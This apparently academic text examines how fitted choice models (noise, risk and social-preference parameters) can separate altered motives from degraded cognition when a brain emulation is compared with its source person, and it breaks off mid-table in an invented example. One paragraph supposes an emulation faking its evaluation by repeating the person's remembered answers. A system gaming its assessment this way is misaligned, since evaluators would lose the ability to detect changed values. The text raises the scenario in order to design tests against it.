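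When the drifts add up, they provide a utility for each option. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) presents an estimator that obtains utilities, drifts and thresholds directly from choices and response times. It doesn't assume a formula for utility, which could reduce misspecification.

Fudenberg and colleagues tried their test only on simulated data, so their results don't yet show how well the model describes people. With 1,000 answers and a constant boundary, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the model 4.8% of the time. When the test allowed a more flexible boundary and compared the times in finer detail, false rejections rose to 11.2%. When the data came from a rival process in which answers arrive at random at a constant rate, tests that assumed a constant boundary always rejected the model, but the most flexible version rejected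 it only 28% of the time.

A person could hardly answer one question 1,000 times without remembering their earlier answers. An emulation could avoid this by restarting from the same saved state before each answer, as long as each run included fresh randomness. Without it, every run would give the same answer after the same number of steps. The analyst may therefore be able to test the model thoroughly on the emulation but only roughly on the person. If the model fails only in the emulation session, the person's baseline session may have been too short to reveal the same problem.

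## What changes when human cognition is impaired

Researchers have fitted these models to the choices of people they had distracted, hurried or tired out, and of people who differ in age, ability or brain damage. Such cases can test the method. A distracted person presumably still wants what they wanted a minute earlier, so if a model fitted to their choices shows new preferences, the same error might occur with an emulation.

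### Distraction and hurry

In *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) had people make choices while doing an N-back task, the memory test that Linssen and Koene include in their battery. Three experiments covered gambles, choices between money now and money later, and strategic interaction with others. The same people also chose without the memory task, so each served as their own comparison, just as a person's baseline session would provide the comparison for their emulation. In all three kinds of choice, the memory task mainly lowered consistency and had less effect on preference, both for individuals and for the group.

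Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, asked the same question about hurried choices between gambles. They used a simple utility function:

U = average payoff + β × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out a gamble's payoffs are, and a negative β means risk aversion. With β = −0.39, an even chance of 80 or 20 has a utility of 50 − 0.39 × 30 = 38.3. The noise parameter divides the utility difference, so it works like 1/θ. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimated β and the noise together for each person, with and without time pressure.

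| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 60 |
| Time limit under pressure | 2 seconds | Set for each person, 4.12 seconds on average |
| Time limit otherwise | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Riskier gamble chosen | 36%, rising to 40% under pressure | 34%, rising to 38% |
| Fitted noise | 0.15, rising to 0.32 | 0.26, rising to 0.36 |
| Average β | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| Change in β under pressure (95% interval) | −0.02 (−0.18 to 0.12) | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) |

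People chose the riskier option slightly more often under time pressure, which on its own would look like a greater willingness to take risks. In the fitted model, however, the change is explained by noisier choices, represented by a lower θ, which fell by 53% in Experiment 1 and 28% in Experiment 2. Olschewski and Rieskamp found the same result whether they used a logit rule or a tremble.

The pattern across items also suggests noise. Under time pressure, people chose the riskier gamble more often when its average payoff was much lower than the safer one's, and less often when it was much higher. Both rates moved towards one half, whereas a stronger preference for risk would have raised both.

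The evidence that preferences stayed the same is weaker. In Experiment 1, the interval for β is consistent with average risk aversion rising by almost half. The interval in Experiment 2 is narrower but still includes a change of about a fifth. The group averages may also hide real changes in individual preferences. In Experiment 1, fitted noise rose for almost every participant, while β rose for some and fell for others.

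Experiment 2 included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. Time pressure made people choose the worse gamble more often. The rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7% when the worse gamble was the riskier one, and from 16.8% to 22.5% when it was the safer one. Random answers on an extra 14% to 17% of these trials would produce about the same increases. But random answers alone can't explain why, even without time pressure, people made more mistakes in favour of safer gambles, so caution apparently affects some choices where it isn't justified.

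### Switching to a simpler rule

A hurried person may also stop weighing every payoff and probability. They might compare the worst payoffs of the two gambles and take the gamble whose worst payoff is noticeably better. They would look at the next-worst payoffs only if the worst ones were similar. Under this rule, a large prize can't make up for a bad worst payoff, so the person will usually look risk-averse.

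Olschewski and Rieskamp added to their model three rules of this kind that make the comparisons in different orders. In Experiment 1, the estimated share of people using one of them rose from 4% without time pressure to 23% with it. In Experiment 2, it rose from 21% to 38%, although the 95% interval for that effect just included zero. Starting with the worst payoffs was the most common order in both experiments.

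Even with these rules in the model, time pressure increased noise among people who weighed everything, and β still didn't change. The estimated effect on noise shrank a little, which fits the simulations by Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, in which people who followed a rule outside the fitted model looked noisy. An emulation short of some cognitive resource might likewise adopt a shortcut, which an analyst who had fitted only one utility function would report as lower reliability or greater caution.

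In the drift-diffusion model, a more specific possible explanation for hurried errors is that time pressure lowers the decision boundary. Olschewski and Rieskamp cite a 1999 study by Dror and colleagues that reached this conclusion with a similar model, but that study didn't test whether risk preference had also changed.

### Where the load experiments disagree

Other experiments have found that a memory load changes how much risk people take. Dominiak and Duersch (2024), in *Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load*, review them:

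- Benjamin and colleagues (2013) had people remember seven digits, and Gerhardt and colleagues (2016) had them remember a pattern of dots. Both found more caution under load, but the effect was significant only when one option was a sure amount.
- Deck and Jahedi (2015) compared remembering one digit with remembering eight. People chose more cautiously under the heavier load, significantly so for gains but not for losses.
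- Deck and colleagues (2021) compared four techniques, including an N-back task and time pressure. All four increased caution.
- Blaywais and Rosenboim (2019) used an eight-digit number and found less caution.

More noise could produce results in either direction, because it pulls choice rates towards one half. In Deck and Jahedi's task, the gamble always had a higher average payoff than the sure amount, so many people may well have preferred it. Noise alone would have made those people look more cautious. Researchers would have to fit noise alongside risk preference to find out whether noise explains the whole effect.

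Another explanation for the results with sure amounts is that distracted people might choose them because they are easier to evaluate than gambles. The time-pressure experiments give this idea little support. In Experiment 1, people chose the riskier gamble less often when the alternative was a sure amount (34% of trials) than when both gambles were complicated (37%). But time pressure did not systematically increase their preference for the simpler option, and in Experiment 2, where simpler gambles had two possible payoffs instead of four, people did not consistently prefer the simpler gambles.

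Dominiak and Duersch ran an experiment with no, low or high cognitive load, in which each person answered six simple questions. Load affected choices between gambles with known probabilities, including questions where one gamble was outright better. It had no effect on choices between two sure amounts, or on whether people avoided gambles with unknown probabilities. When one gamble was outright better, load mainly affected people who did well on reasoning tests, perhaps because only they worked out the answer when not under load.

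Six answers per person are too few to estimate θ for any individual. But the results suggest that load interferes with calculation. If it simply replaced a fixed share of answers with random choices, people would have started choosing the smaller of two sure amounts, and they didn't. An emulation that had the same difficulty with calculation could be perfectly reliable on simple items and erratic on complicated ones, and a single θ would average the two. The analyst could fit a separate θ for simple and complicated items if the baseline session contained enough of each.

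### GARP under a memory load

Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) tested whether a memory load makes people violate GARP. As Dominiak and Duersch describe the experiment, people divided budgets while remembering either a one-digit or an eight-digit number. The longer number had no detectable effect on GARP violations, measured risk attitudes, or how often people chose an option that was outright worse.

This appears to conflict with the N-back experiments, in which load reduced consistency. The type of load may explain the difference. Someone can rehearse eight digits in the background, but an N-back task requires them to update their memory continually. Remembering the digits also had no effect on outright mistakes, which suggests that it may not have been much of a burden.

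The choice of measure may matter too, because GARP tests often miss occasional carelessness. A fitted noise parameter uses every choice, including small departures that never produce a GARP violation. So if an emulation had a normal GARP score but a lower θ, the lower θ could still reflect a mild impairment, though the analyst would first have to rule out misspecification.

### Differences in ability

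*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 correlations between cognitive ability and risk aversion from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.02. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

They then asked whether the design of each task could account for this variation. Andersson and colleagues had already shown that errors on an unbalanced list can look like a risk preference. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues classified each task by how someone answering at random would appear on it:

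| How random answers look | Correlations | Average correlation of ability with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 36 | −0.10 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0.02 |
| Risk-seeking | 14 | 0.01 |

If less able people make more errors, they should appear more cautious on tasks of the first kind, and the negative correlation shows that they do. They should appear bolder on tasks of the last kind, which would make the correlation clearly positive, but it was close to zero.

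A regression that used the exact proportion of items gave a tidier result. The predicted correlation is about 0.11 when the risky option never has the higher average payoff, −0.02 when it has the higher payoff on half of the items, and −0.15 when it always does. The balanced case is close to zero, as it should be if ability affects only errors. (The paper defines this proportion in two opposite ways. Only the definition used here agrees with the averages in the table.)

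Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that reported links between ability and risk preference are spurious. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred errors from task design and did not measure them in each study. They also judged each task against a risk-neutral chooser, but the direction in which errors shift a person's score depends on that person's own preference. It is safest to conclude that task design explains a good part of the disagreement between studies and that any remaining link between ability and risk preference is small.

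Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) provide more direct evidence in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*. They analysed one data set of 1,507 students with 36 measures of risk preference, and another of 522 American adults with 12 measures. For three sets of choices between gambles, they fitted a noise parameter to each person. Noise was lower in people with better working memory (correlations between −0.17 and −0.25) and in people with better number skills (−0.18 and −0.23). The fitted risk preferences were not clearly linked to either ability.

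In questionnaires, people with better working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, with average correlations of 0.06 and 0.10 in the two data sets. Across the behavioural tasks, the average correlation was not significant, but the direction varied by task. In one task, people pump up a virtual balloon for points and lose them all if it bursts. Pumping more usually earns more points, and people with better memory took more risk. They took less risk in the student version of a card-turning game, where caution gave better results.

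Olschewski and colleagues attribute this to more able people tending to maximise their average payoff, which looks like boldness when taking risks raises that payoff and caution when it doesn't. This explains the balloon and card tasks well, but two of the tasks in which risk-taking and high payoffs went together most closely showed no significant link with working memory.

In an emulation, a lost ability to do arithmetic could also look like a change in risk preference. Suppose the person worked out average payoffs and chose accordingly, and the emulation can no longer do this. It will appear more cautious than the person on items where the risky option has the higher average payoff. Including items where the cautious option has the higher average payoff would help distinguish lost arithmetic from increased caution, because the emulation should appear bolder on those if it has only lost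 the arithmetic.

### Stability from one day to another

Within six months, 171 of the students completed all the measures twice. Olschewski and colleagues found no overall link between ability and how much students' answers changed between the two occasions, although one would be expected if lower ability simply meant more error everywhere. They suggest that consistency within a session depends on attention and working memory, while stability over months depends on how changeable a person's preferences are.

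Fatigue produced almost the opposite pattern. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* compared a tired group with a control group, measuring each person's risk premium twice. The risk premium is roughly the average payoff a person would give up to avoid risk. The average premium did not shift, but the correlation between people's first and second premiums was significantly lower in the tired group, for both gains and losses.

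A lower correlation means that people's estimates changed relative to one another. Some people may have become more cautious and others bolder, or their preferences may have stayed the same while noisier choices made each estimate less accurate. A stable group average is therefore weak evidence that any one person was unaffected. The researchers found no such drop in correlation for gambles with unknown probabilities, so fatigue did not make every measure less stable.

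### Ageing as a mixed case

In *Who Dares, Who Errs?*, Pachur, Mata and Hertwig (2017) found changes in both noise and preference. They had 60 younger and 62 older adults make 105 choices between gambles, and fitted cumulative prospect theory, a model with separate parameters for the value of money, the weight given to probabilities, and loss aversion, which means that losing $10 matters more than winning $10.

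In a study by Pachur and colleagues, older adults chose less consistently than younger adults, as we would expect if their cognition had declined. They also showed no loss aversion and weighted the chances of winning more optimistically. The researchers attributed the older group's greater risk taking to differences in mood and emotion, not to lower cognitive ability.

Noise could have contributed to the missing loss aversion. When Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi added randomness in their simulations, a similar preference, disappointment aversion, almost disappeared from the estimates. The link with affect makes a purely cognitive explanation less likely, but it is a correlation between people. The study also compared people of different ages, who grew up in different circumstances, so it can't show how any individual's preferences changed.

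An emulation could go through both changes at once for unrelated reasons. Poor copying might make it less reliable, and its new circumstances might alter its mood. Finding one change doesn't make the other less likely.

### Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe

Brain damage is the closest human parallel to a copying error. The most relevant studies concern the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, where activity rises and falls with how much a person values an option.

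Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, found that people with ventromedial frontal lobe damage were more likely to violate GARP. According to Henri-Bhargava et al. (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, the choices were between real food items. Camille and colleagues concluded that the region is critical for making choices that maximise value.

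The violations could mean that the patients had no coherent preferences, or that their preferences were coherent at any moment but less steady. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, set out to separate these possibilities. They argue that the usual measure, counting cycles (choosing A over B and B over C, but C over A), can't do so.

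To show why, the table gives the chance that each of four hypothetical choosers will produce a cycle when facing every pair once, assuming their answers are independent.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady order | 90% | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Same order, less steady | 60% | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| Strong cycle | 90% | 90% | 10% | 73% |
| Weak cycle | 60% | 60% | 40% | 28% |

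The less steady chooser produces nearly as many cycles as the one whose preferences really are weakly cyclic. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask about each pair many times and look at how often each option is chosen.

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. In each of three categories (artworks, chocolate bars and gambles), they chose five items and presented all 10 possible pairs 15 times, usually over two days. They then tested whether the rates fitted a model in which people always follow some consistent ranking, but the ranking may change from trial to trial. For any three items, the model requires that

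P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The strong cycle fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Yu and colleagues ran a separate test for each person and category. Significant violations appeared in none of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage, one of the 30 on people with other frontal damage, and five of the 60 on healthy participants.

They conclude that the patients' preferences were unstable but coherent. The results clearly count against strong cycles, but noisy choosers can pass the test easily. Someone who tossed a coin every time would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The weak cycle in the table also passes, with 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. One patient chose the higher-ranked artwork between 53% and 73% of the time on every pair, which is so close to one half that the patient could hardly have failed. The more impaired the chooser is, the less we can tell from a pass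 about whether a coherent ranking remains. A pass on the Swait–Louviere test is similarly uninformative when one session is very noisy.

### What the patients' response times add

Yu and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model in which drift depended on how far apart two items were in the person's ranking. They fixed the boundary and estimated the diffusion noise, which averaged 0.12 in people with ventromedial damage, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage. No other parameter differed significantly between the groups.

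The diagnosis of noise depends on which parameter the analyst fixes. If we treat the two groups' drifts as equal, dividing the average boundary and drift by the noise makes both 25% lower in the ventromedial group than in the healthy group. Had Yu and colleagues fixed the noise, as most researchers do, they would therefore have reported that the patients gathered evidence less effectively and decided more hastily. Both descriptions predict the same choices and response times, and θ is about 44% lower in either case.

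Fixing the boundary reportedly gave the best fit. In theory, all the options should fit equally well, so the difference presumably came from the fitting procedure.

The response times do rule out weaker drift as the only problem, because that should have made the patients slower than the healthy group. Instead, they were faster when they chose the lower-ranked item (4.8 seconds on average, against 6.4). They also appeared faster when they chose the higher-ranked one (1.9 seconds against 2.3), though that difference wasn't significant.

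It's less clear where the instability arose. In the model, all the noise comes from gathering evidence during a trial, whereas the ranking test allows preferences to change between trials. In both groups, choices of the lower-ranked item took more than twice as long as other choices. Fluctuating preferences could produce this, but so could the mix of item pairs, because people make more mistakes on close pairs and take longer over them.

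Memory loss is another possible explanation for inconsistent choices. Yu and colleagues point out that people may stay consistent partly by remembering what they chose before, and they cite studies in which damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, also made choices less consistent. A patient who forgot earlier answers would have to evaluate each pair afresh. An emulation with damaged memory could therefore look less reliable even if it valued everything exactly as the person did. So could an emulation restarted from the same saved state before every question, because it would not remember its previous answers.

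Another set of pairs, which people saw only once, gave less consistent evidence. The ventromedial group made 9.9% of these choices against their own ranking, compared with 5.7% for the healthy group. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe made 9.1% against theirs, although their fitted noise was the lowest of any group. With groups this small, one measure can easily suggest an impairment when another does not. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of lesion studies, describes the inconsistency that follows ventromedial damage as small and not always present.

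### Whether the patients wanted different things

Yu and colleagues measured drift against each patient's current ranking. A patient who preferred dark chocolate before the injury and milk chocolate afterwards would have shown no abnormality, provided the new preference was steady. Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so the study can't show whether their preferences had changed.

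Other research suggests that ventromedial frontal damage may change people's preferences. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports that people with this damage bet more under uncertainty, which fits earlier findings that they are less averse to risk. It also cautions that the size of a bet reflects confidence, bias and strategy as well as a taste for risk. Vaidya, Sefranek and Fellows (2017), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage alters how specific attributes are weighed*, link the damage to a change in the weights people give to an option's attributes. If the relative weights changed, the patients' preferences changed too.

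Damage to one region may therefore affect both reliability and preference, and a study that measures only one will miss changes in the other. The patients' choices of chocolate or art are also weak evidence of whether they still cared as much about other people.

### Testing the method on the person first

None of these studies could establish how much noise an impairment had added. Helzner's work on language models came closer because he set the sampling temperature himself, but fitted sensitivity changed with temperature in only two of four cases.

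A person planning to be scanned could provide a more relevant test by completing part of the baseline session normally and part during an N-back task or under a time limit, with the same items in both. If θ fell under load and w stayed within its usual range, the analyst would have some evidence that the model could detect impairment in this person. If w also fell, a similar fall in the emulation would be much weaker evidence that the emulation had come to care less about other people.

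## Deciding between altered motives and degraded cognition

If a memory task lowered the person's own w, impaired thinking would have changed a parameter meant to describe what they want. Losing interest in a task can also make someone answer carelessly, which lowers the fitted noise parameter θ. A change in either parameter could therefore reflect altered motives or degraded cognition, and the analyst needs evidence from outside the fitted choices to tell which.

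### How blurred amounts can look like caution

People who glance at a cloud of dots can estimate how many there are, but their estimates get rougher as the number grows. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people often judge money in the same way. Someone who reads "$30" knows exactly what it means and could repeat it, but weighs up the gamble using only a rough sense of the amount. In their model:

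1. Each amount produces a noisy impression, centred on the logarithm of the amount, with a standard deviation of ν.
2. The chooser also has expectations about which amounts usually come up. On the same logarithmic scale, these have a standard deviation of σ.
3. The chooser combines the two into a best estimate, in which the impression gets a share β = σ² / (σ² + ν²) of the weight. A noisier impression pulls the estimate further towards the typical amount.
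4. The chooser takes the gamble if its probability times the estimated prize exceeds the estimated sure amount.

This chooser has no dislike of risk and simply tries to make as much money as possible on average. Even so, they are indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble with probability p only when

prize / sure amount = (1/p)^(1/β)

With an even chance and no blurring, the prize has to be twice the sure amount for the chooser to be indifferent. Khaw and colleagues estimated ν = 0.07 and σ = 0.26 for one participant in a 1951 experiment, which makes β 0.93 and raises the required ratio to 2.10. Doubling ν would lower β to 0.78 and raise the ratio to 2.45. An analyst who inferred the exponent α of the power utility function from these indifference points would get exactly β, and would report that α had fallen from 0.93 to 0.78, a clear rise in risk aversion, although the chooser's goal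 had not changed.

The same arithmetic works for money divisions, although this goes beyond the published model. If the chooser blurs both the money they give up and the money the stranger gains, w replaces p. Someone whose true w is 0.5 would appear to have a w of 0.48 with the original blurring and 0.41 with twice as much.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor made little difference to most choices, as the model predicts. The model also fitted better than standard random-utility models with the same number of parameters. Students who chose more randomly tended to be more cautious. But the researchers estimated the blurring from the same choices it was meant to explain, so the fit is only indirect evidence that blurring causes caution.

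Newer evidence comes from brain scans. De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, showed 30 people a gamble and a sure amount one after the other, so they had to remember the first. When the gamble came first, people were close to risk-neutral at the lowest stakes and clearly risk-averse at the highest, as if they remembered small prizes as larger than they were and large prizes as smaller. Showing the sure amount first changed their apparent attitude to risk at all stakes. People also chose less consistently and were further from risk-neutral when their parietal cortex, which represents quantities, carried noisier signals for the amounts.

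The effect of order is hard to explain as a change in values, since the same people faced the same options. It also means that an emulation with a poorer sense of quantity could look more cautious or bolder than the person, depending on the stakes and the order, so both sessions should present the options in the same order. Under the blurring account, extra caution must come with extra randomness if the chooser's expectations stay the same. The analyst can test this, because a drop in α with no loss of reliability would count against the account.

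### How complicated items can look like risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compares how people value gambles with how they value riskless payments that resemble them. In an example from the research-methods blog Data Colada, the gamble is a 10% chance of $25, and its riskless "mirror" pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same ways as the gambles, and those who misvalued one most tended to misvalue the other most. Attitudes to risk can't explain mistakes about a guaranteed payment, so Oprea attributes much of the behaviour to the difficulty of working out what complicated options are worth.

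Critics replied that 75% of participants had made at least one mistake on the training questions. Among the rest, the median person showed no such pattern with mirrors. Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern still appears in this smaller group's mean. Both could be right, because a minority who all err in the same direction will shift the mean without shifting the median.

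*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) helps to settle the matter with a larger set of experiments. In these, 999 people chose between options shown as bags of coloured tickets. Some items were gambles. In others, every ticket paid the same, but people had to multiply to find out how much. Everyone also filled in tables stating what each colour paid and how likely it was, either after all their choices or just before each one.

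| | Tables after all the choices | Table before each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices on riskless items | 24% | 11% |
| Sure amount chosen over a gamble | 76% | 74% |

A risk-neutral person would have taken the sure amount half the time. Working through the items removed more than half the mistakes but hardly affected people's caution. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the "risk aversion" on riskless items came mainly from people who had mistaken them for gambles. Ordinary caution therefore doesn't seem to come mostly from misunderstanding. Blurring could still explain part of it, since someone can fill in a table perfectly and then weigh the amounts only roughly.

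### When caring less looks like thinking worse

Accuracy also depends on how much people want to be accurate. When Bernheim and colleagues paid a bonus only to people who had filled in the relevant table correctly, the share of gamble tables with errors fell from 13% to 9%, even though nobody's arithmetic had improved. An emulation that found the session pointless might make extra errors for the same reason, and its θ would fall even if its abilities were intact.

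Linssen and Koene note that carelessness, random answers and deliberate faking can distort test results, and that tests can include checks for inconsistency and exaggeration. They also raise the possibility that test results could decide an emulation's moral status, which would give it a strong reason to do well. An emulation that had new values but remembered the baseline session could repeat the person's answers, and the fitted parameters would look unchanged. New items with real money at stake would make this harder, because the emulation would have to work out what the person would have chosen and sometimes give up what it wanted.

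### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

More choices can't solve the problem on their own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a chooser into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the chooser's skills, biases and limitations. Suppose an observer already knows what the chooser would do in every possible situation, and now wants to work out the reward function:

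1. Pick any reward function at all, such as wanting strangers to be as poor as possible.
2. Imagine a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. Together, the two match the observations perfectly.

Unless the analyst assumes something about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The analyst therefore cannot recover even the ratio of the weights, which can still be estimated under the general scale problem.

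The obvious reply is that such a planner is absurd and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of these:

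- The chooser wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- At every moment, the chooser wants to do exactly what it does, and it always succeeds.
- At every moment, the chooser wants to avoid exactly what it does, and it always fails.

All three explanations are about as simple as possible, so a preference for simplicity can't rule them out. It also can't rule out a reversed version of the sensible explanation, in which the chooser has the opposite goals and always picks the worst way of pursuing them. The softmax rule has the same ambiguity. Changing the sign of θ and of every weight leaves θ·ΔU unchanged, and analysts exclude the sign-flipped solution only by assuming that θ is positive.

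These results hold for any programming language in which the extra code is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones. They point to the amount of detail needed to describe human biases and to the long failure to find a simple theory of them. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate the sensible explanation from its reversal.

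Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. The methods described so far rely on several, such as the assumption that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Because an emulation is copied from a person, it is also sensible to start by assuming that as little as possible has changed, but a small copying error could damage either a goal or a skill.

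Later work shows how prediction tests can give some support to an assumption about planning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assumed that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. They tested their method on people crossing a simulated street and overtaking on a simulated highway. In episodes not used for fitting, it predicted 65% of actions on the street and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

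Better predictions are a good reason to prefer one planner to another, although other pairs of rewards and planners would predict the same actions. Kim and colleagues also found that their inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard method. An analyst can make a similar check by fitting both sessions under several plausible choice rules. If w decreases under every rule, the conclusion depends less on any one of them.

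An emulation also offers evidence that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his confident bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but if Alice were a program, her code could show which calculation led to the call. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody knows that for most brain activity.

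### Tests that can break the tie

Five kinds of evidence can help, given the ordinary assumption that the chooser is trying to get what it wants:

| Test | If motives changed | If cognition degraded |
|---|---|---|
| One option is plainly better | Few errors, unless the chooser has stopped caring about the payoff | More errors, though mild damage may not show |
| Separate cognitive tests | Scores like the person's | Lower scores |
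| Higher stakes | New preference remains, but careless errors become rarer | Errors remain common |
| More time | New preference remains | Fewer errors if the chooser was too hasty |
| Simpler presentation | New preference remains | Errors and any false preference shrink |

Very easy items can miss a real problem. Khaw and colleagues would not expect anyone to choose $20 over $22, because people can compare those numbers without using a rough sense of quantity. Riskless items that need a calculation are more sensitive, provided the emulation recognises that they are riskless. A table like the one Bernheim and colleagues used can check this, but it shouldn't be the only check. When riskless items had a table before each choice, about a quarter of the wrong choices came after a correct table.

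Comparing two clouds of dots is a particularly useful cognitive test because it measures blurring without involving money. In the model that Khaw and colleagues use, someone with ν = 0.15 picks the larger of 20 and 24 dots about 80% of the time, and someone with ν = 0.30 about 67% of the time. They cite a 2018 study by Garcia and colleagues in which people with a less precise sense of number chose between gambles more randomly and more cautiously. Estimates of ν tend to be higher for dots than for written numbers, so the analyst should compare changes in ν rather than its level. An apathetic emulation could also do badly on any of these tests, so there is good reason to repeat them for a larger reward.

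Raising the stakes can itself change how cautious people appear. Khaw and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury in which people became more risk-averse as real prizes grew. A later paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), explains such shifts by cognitive noise. When the stakes rise, the analyst should therefore look at errors on riskless items, not α. The reward also has to be something the emulation still wants.

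Extra time must be measured on the emulation's own clock. The presentation can be simplified by showing each gamble's average payoff, but the emulation may take that as a hint that it should choose the gamble with the higher average.

Asking the emulation how confident it feels is less helpful. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in some of their choices between gambles. People gave a worry that they had chosen badly as a main reason for only 22% of these choices, and the riskiness of the option they had picked as a main reason for half.

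The person should take all these tests before the scan. Otherwise the analyst can compare the emulation only with other people.

### Rerunning a choice from a saved state

Linssen and Koene discuss keeping backups of an emulation and point out that engineers could easily run and compare versions with different time steps or numerical precision. The rest of this subsection is inference about what such control would allow.

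Engineers can restart the emulation from the same saved state with the same random inputs and change one detail of the question, for example by raising the stranger's gain a dollar at a time until the answer switches. Nothing else differs between runs, which no experiment on a living person can guarantee, so the extra money must have caused the switch.

Fresh random inputs answer a different question. After 1,000 restarts from one saved state, the share of generous answers gives the choice probability to within about three percentage points. Engineers can repeat this with states saved on different days:

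| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady leaning | 61% | 63% | 62% | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Shifting leaning | 95% | 20% | 88% | 41% | 66% | 62% |

In the first row, nearly all the randomness arises while the emulation is making the choice. In the second, much of it comes from differences between days, such as a change in mood or preference. Engineers could try refreshing the random inputs to one brain region at a time to find out whether the noise within a choice arises in valuing the options or in acting, but they would need to know what each region does.

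The person was never tested this way. If they chose the generous division in 73% of trials, the other 27% could reflect noise within each choice, changes between days, or both. High noise within each of the emulation's choices might therefore be a fault in the emulation or a faithful copy of the person. For a fair comparison with the baseline, the emulation should complete the original session once, in the same order and with its memory running.

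Reruns also don't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They show what the emulation would do in more situations, but Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows this for every situation. Reruns also raise an ethical problem, because each restart might be an experience for someone whose moral status is unsettled.

### Matching results to a verdict

The table combines the fitted parameters with the tests. "Steady" means the whole interval for the change lies within the margin set before the comparison.

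| Preference parameters | Fitted noise | Other evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Test scores match the person's | No important change found |
| Changed | Steady | Test scores match, and the change survives simpler presentation | Altered motives |
| Steady | Higher | Lower test scores, even at higher stakes | Degraded cognition |
| Steady | Higher | Errors disappear at higher stakes | Less care, with ability intact |
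| Changed | Higher | Lower test scores, and the change fades with simpler presentation | Degraded cognition that looks like a new preference |
| Changed | Higher | Lower test scores, but the change survives simpler presentation | Probably both |
| Steady or changed | Higher | Choices still satisfy GARP, and a broader utility function removes the extra noise | A motive or rule that the first model left out |
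| Ratios steady, all weights lower | Not separable from the weights | Low scores on everything, whatever the reward | Cannot tell general apathy from general damage |
| Interval extends beyond the margin | Any | Inconclusive | Cannot tell without more evidence |

These readings rest on normative assumptions, which a report should state. An analyst can also reach different verdicts on different preferences in the same emulation.

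### A full case, from fitted numbers to report

The figures in this case are invented. Over eight days before a scan, a person makes 500 choices between gambles and 400 between ways of dividing money, and takes the other tests. The emulation later does the same. Standard errors are in brackets, and θ is on a money scale.

| | Person | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| α, from the gambles | 0.92 (0.03) | 0.77 (0.04) |
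| w, from the money divisions | 0.49 (0.04) | 0.40 (0.05) |
| θ, relative to the person's | 1 | 0.52 |
| Errors choosing between $20 and $22 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
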